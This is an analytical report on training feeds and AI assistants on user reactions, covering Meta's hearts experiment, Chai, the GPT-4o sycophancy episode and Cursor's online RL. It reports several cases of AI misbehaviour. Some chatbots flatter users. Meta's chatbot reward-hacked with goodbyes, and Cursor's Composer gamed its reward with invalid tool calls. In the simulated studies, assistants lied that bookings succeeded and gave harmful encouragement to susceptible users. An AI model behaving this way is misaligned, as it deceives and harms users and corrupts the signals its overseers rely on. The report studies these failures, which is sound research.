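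On X, researchers have changed feeds without the company's help. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports an experiment with 1,256 American users, published in *Science*. People felt colder towards the opposing party when the researchers moved hostile political posts up the feed, and warmer when they moved them down. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain put the shift at two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a change that ordinarily takes about three years. Milli and colleagues cite work by Tiziano Piccardi's team on Twitter in which demoting such posts did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

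These researchers decided for themselves which posts to demote. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, let users' own ideals decide. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained separate models to predict each answer. Then they gave 6,488 new participants one recommendation each, based on either the actual or the ideal preference, or chosen at random. The 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed responded as follows:

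| Response | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The engagement-friendly article did better on clicks and enjoyment, while the other did better on every measure of whether readers had benefited. Like the addiction research on liking, this result separates enjoying something from endorsing it. However, both models learned from self-reports, so the experiment did not compare a stated wish with a purely implicit signal. A single article is also a weak test of whether people would return to a feed of worthwhile ones. If the three groups were of equal size, about 4,300 people received a personalised recommendation, and the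 two models chose the same article for roughly 40% of them. With ten articles to choose from, the models would agree about 10% of the time by chance.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined why the news young adults engage with differs from the news they say they want. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with unreliable sources in a mock feed. The interviewees blamed algorithms that favoured engagement over quality. When they curated a feed for a fictional person, they rated it as better and more satisfying than one designed for engagement. They included entertaining posts that suited the character alongside serious reporting.

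Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose reactions matched their stated preferences, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common a mismatch is. The interviewees also judged feeds they had made themselves. They probably behaved more responsibly when choosing for someone else than they would on their own phones late at night.

### What platforms found in their own tests

Companies can run much larger and longer experiments than academics, but they rarely publish them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop for 18 experts, including staff from seven platforms. Much of the evidence came from holdout groups, which are users a company keeps on an older version of a product to measure the effect of a change.

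Ranking feeds by engagement brings people back. Several platforms kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return. In experiments in 2020, switching users to such a feed cut their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed long-term saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

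In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. These results probably differ from those of the Twitter audits because the ordinary feeds on both platforms used quality scores as well as predicted engagement. A quality score rates a post regardless of who sees it, for example by how likely it is to be clickbait.

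Quality scores and engagement often conflict. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". To measure the effect of its quality scores, Facebook removed some of them for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

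YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout group's. Companies usually test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would have favoured the clickbait on Facebook and the tabloid videos on YouTube.

Both results fit the idea that a feed can hold people's attention while giving them less reason to return. Practitioners with long experience of ranking systems argue in Lawfare that companies don't optimise for engagement alone, because they need a platform that lasts. Facebook and YouTube had a commercial reason to protect quality in these cases, but that reason applies only to content that eventually drives people away.

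### The limits of asking

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys in ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, describes the practice as "far from pervasive" across the industry. A platform can show surveys at random, so the answers, unlike clicks and settings, don't come mainly from its most active users.

Few users answer survey questions, so a platform has to train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One company at the workshop reported that such predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. A correlation that low explains only 4% of the variation in answers, but the predictions can still be useful for ranking. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean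 answer. This is about twice the gap in ratings that Milli and colleagues found for political tweets. In practice the gain would be smaller, since platforms mix these predictions with many others.

Wording also changes the answers. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most answers are favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

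*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats survey answers as a direct reflection of "true satisfaction". It offers a way to train on these answers together with clicks and viewing, but the quality of the answers is limited by the quality of the question.

Platforms could instead let users adjust their own feeds, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use the controls. Defaults have a large effect, as they did in the retirement savings plans. When Meta offered an option to hide like counts, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people want to see likes.

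User controls can still provide useful information about content. Facebook found that clicks on the X that dismisses a post helped it identify what users disliked. Using these clicks in ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

People may also struggle to describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to write a description of their ideal Bluesky feed. An AI interviewer then questioned some of them about things they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of jokes. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. Others who received similar written instructions without an interview split almost evenly. So a stated preference depends partly on how much help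 people get in forming it.

Raising people's overall satisfaction with a platform is harder still. In 2018, Facebook made a major change to its ranking to promote "meaningful social interaction". The share of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by just 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A company would need about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect an effect of 0.01.

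This doesn't prove that ranking has little effect on well-being. A large effect on one user in a hundred would barely change the average. Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone, such as writers and publishers adapting their posts to the algorithm.

### Meta's results since the workshop

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that item-level surveys improved retention. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a survey that asks users how well a short video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules of thumb identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48% of the time. A model trained on the survey responses raised this to 63%.

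Meta then used the model to adjust rankings in a test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reported better retention, without saying by how much. The improvement in ratings is unsurprising, since Meta trained the model on the same survey. The rise in engagement is more informative because it shows that engagement and stated interest can increase together. But a question about interests doesn't measure whether people approve of those interests. For example, someone trying to give up celebrity gossip could accurately rate a gossip video as a perfect match for their interests.

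The choice of survey question mattered even more in *Retentive Relevance*, also from Meta, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues. The researchers asked different users one of three questions: whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or whether they were likely to return to the platform for more like it. Each question got roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries. A model based on users' past behaviour predicted correctly 78% of the time whether they would come back the next day. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while neither of the other questions significantly improved it.

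A user who wishes they could quit might truthfully answer "very likely" to the question about returning. Of the three questions, "worth your time" probably comes closest to measuring a considered preference, but a company that judged surveys by how well they predicted return visits would drop it. A platform can therefore base its ranking on what users say and still optimise for retention.

One Meta report found that a survey about interests improved retention, and another found that it didn't predict who would return. These findings are compatible. A person's opinion of one video says little about whether they will return the next day, but improving thousands of recommendations could still make them more likely to come back.

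When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers about returning in a live ranking system, users reported less content and marked fewer videos as "not interested". Visits per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The test lasted 14 days, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish long-term value for users. After 14 days of YouTube's test, demoting tabloid videos would still have looked like a mistake.

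### Which reactions match people's wishes

Likes and reposts usually express approval, so they are reasonable evidence of what people want, particularly outside politics. Dismissals are rarer but clearer evidence, because people seldom dismiss a post by accident or to start an argument. But a repost can match the user's values and still be bad for the feed. For example, a false rumour about a rival party may suit the person who reposts it. Several platforms at the workshop found that widely reshared posts tended to be of low quality.

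Replies diverge most from stated preferences, especially replies to political posts by strangers. Platforms still have a reason to value them. Workshop participants reported that reactions requiring more effort, such as long comments, tended to be better signs that a user would stay with the platform. An angry paragraph takes as much effort as a kind one, so a system that measures effort but ignores the subject and the relationship between the users will treat them alike.

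In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political or health content differently from other posts. According to Bier, X instead adjusts for the relationship between users. Adjusting by subject or relationship is more precise than reducing the weight of every reply, which would also demote conversations between friends.

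Much less is known about viewing time, although short-video apps depend on it heavily. Epstein and colleagues compared people's values with their likes, reposts and replies, but not with how long they looked at each post. Milli and colleagues studied an algorithm that combined ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for two minutes, and could not separate their effects. A platform could isolate viewing time by asking users about randomly chosen videos and comparing their answers with how long they watched.

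## Assistants trained on live user reactions

A feed ranks what other people have written, but an assistant writes its own replies, and training can change all of them. If enough users put hearts on cheerful replies, the developer can make the assistant more cheerful with everyone, including people who never react.

### From a tap to a reward

The developer first logs each reaction with the conversation that led to it, then uses these records to train a reward model to estimate how likely a reply is to get the same reaction. The developer needs this model because reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of new replies that no user will see.

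Developers usually combine the reward model's score with others, such as ratings for accuracy and safety, and the result depends on the weights. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the assistant writes one frank reply and one flattering reply:

| Reply | Quality score | Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | Total with 20% weight on thumbs-up | Total with 30% weight on thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
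| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In a hypothetical example, training favours a frank reply over a flattering one when user reactions have a weight of 20%, but favours the flattering one when the weight is 30%. A small change in a weight can have this effect whenever two replies have similar scores.

User reactions can also shape an assistant that isn't trained on them. In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions of the assistant to random groups of users and compares the groups' reactions. If the developer always releases the version that gets more thumbs-ups, the assistant will drift towards whatever earns them.

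### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the method. The researchers worked at Meta, whose chatbot, Meta AI, lets users press and hold a reply to give it a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers call hearts an implicit signal, although users give them deliberately to show approval, much like a thumbs-up.

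The researchers considered several other signals, including whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave hearts were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, even after adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on that day. The link was weaker for thumbs-ups, and thumbs-downs were linked to lower retention. But someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and return, so getting other users to give more hearts might not bring any of them back.

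Hearts also come disproportionately from conversations in which people bond with the chatbot, get recommendations or work on personal writing. People often give them as a friendly way to end a chat. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and leaves satisfied probably hasn't given a heart.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They included extra replies with hearts to raise their share of the examples from 0.1% to 10%. The model sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

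Han and colleagues checked the reward model by using it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts when real users had tried those versions. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that would get fewer hearts. They warn that the score alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

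They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
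| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, which is only 280 more per million replies. Its helpfulness score, from a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%, and safety also got worse. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that training for hearts maintained helpfulness and safety.

The moderate version gained about 97 hearts per million, with a margin of error of about 90. That margin treats every prompt as independent, but the researchers assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions. A few users who give many hearts could shift the rate, so the real margin is probably wider and the moderate version's gain may be due to chance. The aggressive version's gain is large enough that this matters less.

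### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Training for hearts made the chatbot bubblier, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed the length of its replies. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes arose because people often gave a heart as they left a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and reinforcement learning then led the assistant to say goodbye more often. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* includes a conversation in which a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version replied with repeated warm farewells. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its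 score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

Users who left a heart at the end of a good conversation were probably expressing thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model attributed the heart to the last message. Collecting more hearts of the same kind wouldn't correct this mistake about cause.

In a subtler example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline reply and the one that scored higher for hearts both offered sympathy and asked whether the user would like to talk. The baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply ended with reassurance and a list of resources. Some users would prefer the second ending, but others might find it easier to start talking after a direct question.

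Meta had scored hearts and helpfulness on separate sets of prompts, so a cheerful goodbye could earn a high heart score without being helpful. Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. That should stop the assistant from saying goodbye to people who have just asked a question. It would do less to reduce flattery, because a useful answer can also flatter.

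### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

The makers of Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, tried rewarding replies that kept users talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how they labelled replies according to what users did next. One label counted a reply as good if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would count as successes and the last two as failures, even if the user left because dinner was ready. Another label counted a reply as good unless the user pressed a button to get a different one.

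Chai's chatbot wrote four replies each time, and a small reward model chose which one the user saw, a method called best-of-N sampling. Chai did not retrain the chatbot on the labels, so the method could only select from what the chatbot already tended to write. Choosing among four candidates per message can still change a conversation considerably.

The researchers compared three reward models with no reward model at all, giving each to a separate group of new users for 30 days:

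| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If Chai had judged the three by conversation length, it would have chosen the one that brought back the fewest users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third may not really differ, but the first looks worse than the third.

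The result fits the two-selves model, in which gripping content can lengthen a visit without making the next one more attractive. It also fits the simpler explanation that people continue a conversation for many reasons, including to correct a chatbot that misunderstood them, whereas asking for a different reply is a fairly clear complaint. But the three reward models all appear to have reduced such requests by about 8%, so avoiding bad replies can't easily explain why their effects on retention differed. The paper also reads like a draft, with some results given only as "X%", so its exact numbers may not be reliable.

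Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. A reward model trained to predict four stars barely lengthened conversations, while models trained to avoid one- or two-star replies lengthened them by nearly 10%.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back, and that this is the point of a social chatbot. They didn't ask users whether they were glad to have spent the time. This is a serious gap for a companion app, since a lonely person may return to it every evening even though they would much rather have a friend.

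### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a new signal can dilute the primary one even if the primary signal's own weight stays the same. For example, if the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the company adds a thumbs-up score with a weight of 0.5, the primary signal's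 share of the total weight falls from 100% to about 67%.

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". A firmer answer would require training a version with everything except the thumbs data, and OpenAI does not report doing so. The company also notes that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It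 decided to release the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured success by thumbs-ups, which OpenAI had also added to the training reward. Either a better assistant or a more flattering one could have passed. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but the testers were judging the replies against OpenAI's published principles, which discourage sycophancy.

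On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and it restored an older version over the following day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account in May, it said it would change its release process to test for sycophancy, treat personality or reliability problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early.

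### What reporters learned about the launch

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate updates and ran A/B tests on the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One update, known internally as HH, was the clear winner. Users preferred its replies and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

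This makes OpenAI's promise to focus on long-term satisfaction harder to interpret. If the company measures satisfaction by return visits, that would have favoured HH too. A test lasting months might have given a different answer, as YouTube's did for tabloid videos, but people may never tire of flattery.

The two accounts also differ on the warnings. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results.

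Employees traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. In public, OpenAI was less definite but also pointed to the thumbs data. Using an A/B test to pick one of several candidates would have added to the problem, whatever the training data. If some candidates flattered more than others and users rewarded flattery, the test would have tended to select a more flattering one.

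GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Returning to an even older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-4o had been learning from users' choices long before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal story about a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they picked. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between replies from two models.

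LM Arena collects the same kind of choice that LUPO trains on, so some of this success was predictable. The success may still reflect a real improvement, since clear and friendly replies are worth having. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

Replacing users with paid raters would not remove the incentive to flatter. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preference often scored convincing flattery higher than accurate answers. Paid raters can at least follow instructions to check the facts, while a user who asks about a rash usually can't check the answer.

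### Friendliness, growth and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as less effusively agreeable. Many users found it cold, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Palazzolo and Drew's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* traces a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth to that release, though users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they had expected. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

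In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the story Low reproduces, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the increase in daily users a "wow" bump. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from being too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Without the weights or test results, outsiders can't tell how much changed.

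OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said publicly that only about 0.1% of users still used the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by To Vima, that the company had also found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

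Users' reactions to losing GPT-4o complicate the idea that people would reject a flattering assistant if they thought about it. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them to keep the model. One man said it had talked him out of suicide and led him to repair his relationship with his parents. He was looking back over almost a year, so his judgement is better evidence of a considered preference than a quick thumbs-up. But the people who signed had chosen to keep using GPT-4o, and those it had harmed or bored would be much less likely to sign. Altman said some users loved the model and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

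Both groups could be right about their own experience, and an average can't represent both. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse. But at that rate, about seven people in an A/B test of 10,000 would show such signs, and their ratings would have almost no effect on the result. Some might give a thumbs-up to replies that reinforced their delusions.

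Regulators have also taken an interest in the training methods. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight states filed in October. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled over social media. Such cases could eventually make public how much weight OpenAI gave to user feedback.

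### Learning from code that people accept

Programmers' reactions to an assistant are more informative. They accept a suggestion or ignore it, keep the code or delete it, and often find out within an hour whether it works. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published two accounts of training on these reactions.

Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

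0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of +0.15 and is worth showing, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15 and is not. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors. Unlike a feed score that only adds up engagement, this reward penalizes interrupting people.

After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would again accept about 30, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1. The improvement is therefore almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions. This is a real benefit, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rate might think programmers were getting more useful code.

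Even pressing a key is an imperfect measure. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that uses acceptance directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. The system records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who reads a long suggestion for eleven seconds and then accepts it would count as having rejected it.

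Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect responses, retrain the model, test it and release a new version in about five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. When Chai deliberately delayed its chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

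Training Composer on live user responses also produced reward hacks. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Because these examples never counted against it, Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of writing risky code. The number of edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. A detail in how Meta scored replies had also affected how often its chatbot asked questions, but that chatbot learned to ask too few rather than too many.

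Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because people with work to do will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher score must mean a better model. The first point is fairly convincing for code, since someone whose program crashes will complain, and the company can treat the complaint as a bug report. But someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may not discover the error until they have lost their money, and the company will already have recorded their reaction as positive.

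### Training on a reaction and releasing by it

The published accounts show how often companies train an assistant on one kind of reaction and then use the same kind to decide whether it has improved:

| Product | Reactions used to train it or select its replies | Reactions used to compare versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chai (2023) | Continued chats, requests for another reply, star ratings | Conversation length, requests for another reply, retention |
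| Meta AI (2025 experiment) | Hearts | Hearts |
| ChatGPT (2025) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, daily return |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Acceptance rate, number of suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to its work, including edits | Edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups |

Using the same user reaction to train a model and to evaluate it is a reasonable way to check whether training achieved its immediate aim, but it can't show whether the aim was a good one. That requires a second measure that would go wrong in a different way. Chai had retention, which exposed the weakness of training for longer conversations, and Meta had the helpfulness score.

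Tests for sycophancy can serve the same purpose. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, had developed one by 2022. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes, the company reports using an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people sought advice, to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged and gave praise only where the ideas deserved it. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company that looked only at the overall rate would miss the subjects on which its assistant was most sycophantic.

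The classifier also has weaknesses. It was trained by the company whose product it evaluates, and even people find it difficult to decide how much praise an idea deserves. But its errors don't depend on whether the user enjoyed the reply, so it can detect a problem that users reward with a thumbs-up. It would become less useful if a company began training the assistant to score well on it.

None of these companies reports using gaze or brain activity as a training signal, perhaps because enough data would be hard to collect. Meta trained its reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts. At one heart per thousand replies, collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million replies, which Meta can log at little extra cost. The EEG study of online banners had 25 participants. A company that wanted brain data on a scale similar to Meta's would have to persuade a vast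 number of users to wear electrodes while they chat. A phone's camera might track gaze more cheaply, but a long look at a reply would be as hard to interpret as a long look at a label.

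## Controlled studies of assistants that seek approval

A company that logs thumbs-up ratings rarely learns what its users do after they close the app, or how they would have done with a blunter assistant. Researchers can study both by randomly assigning people to different assistants and questioning them later. But it would be unethical to train an assistant on the approval of, say, real people struggling with drugs, so some researchers have used simulated users instead.

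### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B, as assistants, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In each round, the assistants talked with these simulated users, and the researchers retrained them to write more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. The assistants acted as therapists, booking agents, advisers to people considering something risky, and partners for political discussion.

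The assistant had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated patients to act on harmful urges and agreeing with extreme political views. As a booking agent, it learned to claim that bookings had gone through when its booking tool had failed. The customers' ratings were misleading because they couldn't see the error and rated the reply as if it were true, not because they enjoyed flattery.

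The researchers then changed the therapy simulation so that only 2% of patients would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these patients from clues in their background. It gave them harmful encouragement and treated the other 98% properly.

As an invented example of why this can happen, suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate a harmful reply +1, while everyone else rates it −1. If the assistant can't tell users apart, the harmful reply averages 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96, and training discourages it. If the assistant can tell them apart, it can give the harmful reply only to susceptible users, gaining +1 from each and losing nothing with the rest. A company that watched only its average rating would see an improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change either, since the model trained with 2% susceptible patients scored about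 the same on them as before.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove conversations with harmful replies often helped, but the booking agent then stopped lying about bookings and started talking customers out of their trips. When the researchers let the therapist write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the patient, so the reasoning might have reassured a reviewer.

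These were small models from 2024, and the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had designed them to. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) also produced an assistant that targeted certain users, and compared it with the more usual case in empathy training, where the assistant can't see what each user wants. In theory, such an assistant learns whatever pleases users on average. In the example above, that would protect the susceptible 2%. But if half of users reward validation with +1 and the other half only mildly dislike it, at −0.2, the average is +0.4 and the assistant learns to validate everyone, which is the kind of outcome the study's title refers to.

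Simulated users can also be a poor substitute for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people became only slightly more sycophantic over a conversation and remained less sycophantic than the models. Simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response and became more sycophantic than the model. They also sought a closer relationship with it than real people did. An assistant trained on simulated users may therefore learn to please users who are unlike most real people.

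Sycophancy may not come only from training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found it in models that had only learned to predict text, although a later attempt to find it in OpenAI's models failed. It also cites an analysis of Anthropic data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Training on approval probably strengthens a tendency that some models already have.

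### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done, and report that the models did so 49% more often than humans. This appears to be an average of three very different figures. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users 48 percentage points more often than humans, whose rate was 39%. The models also sided with 51% of people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers had picked posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong. A randomly chosen human adviser would presumably have sided with some of those people too.

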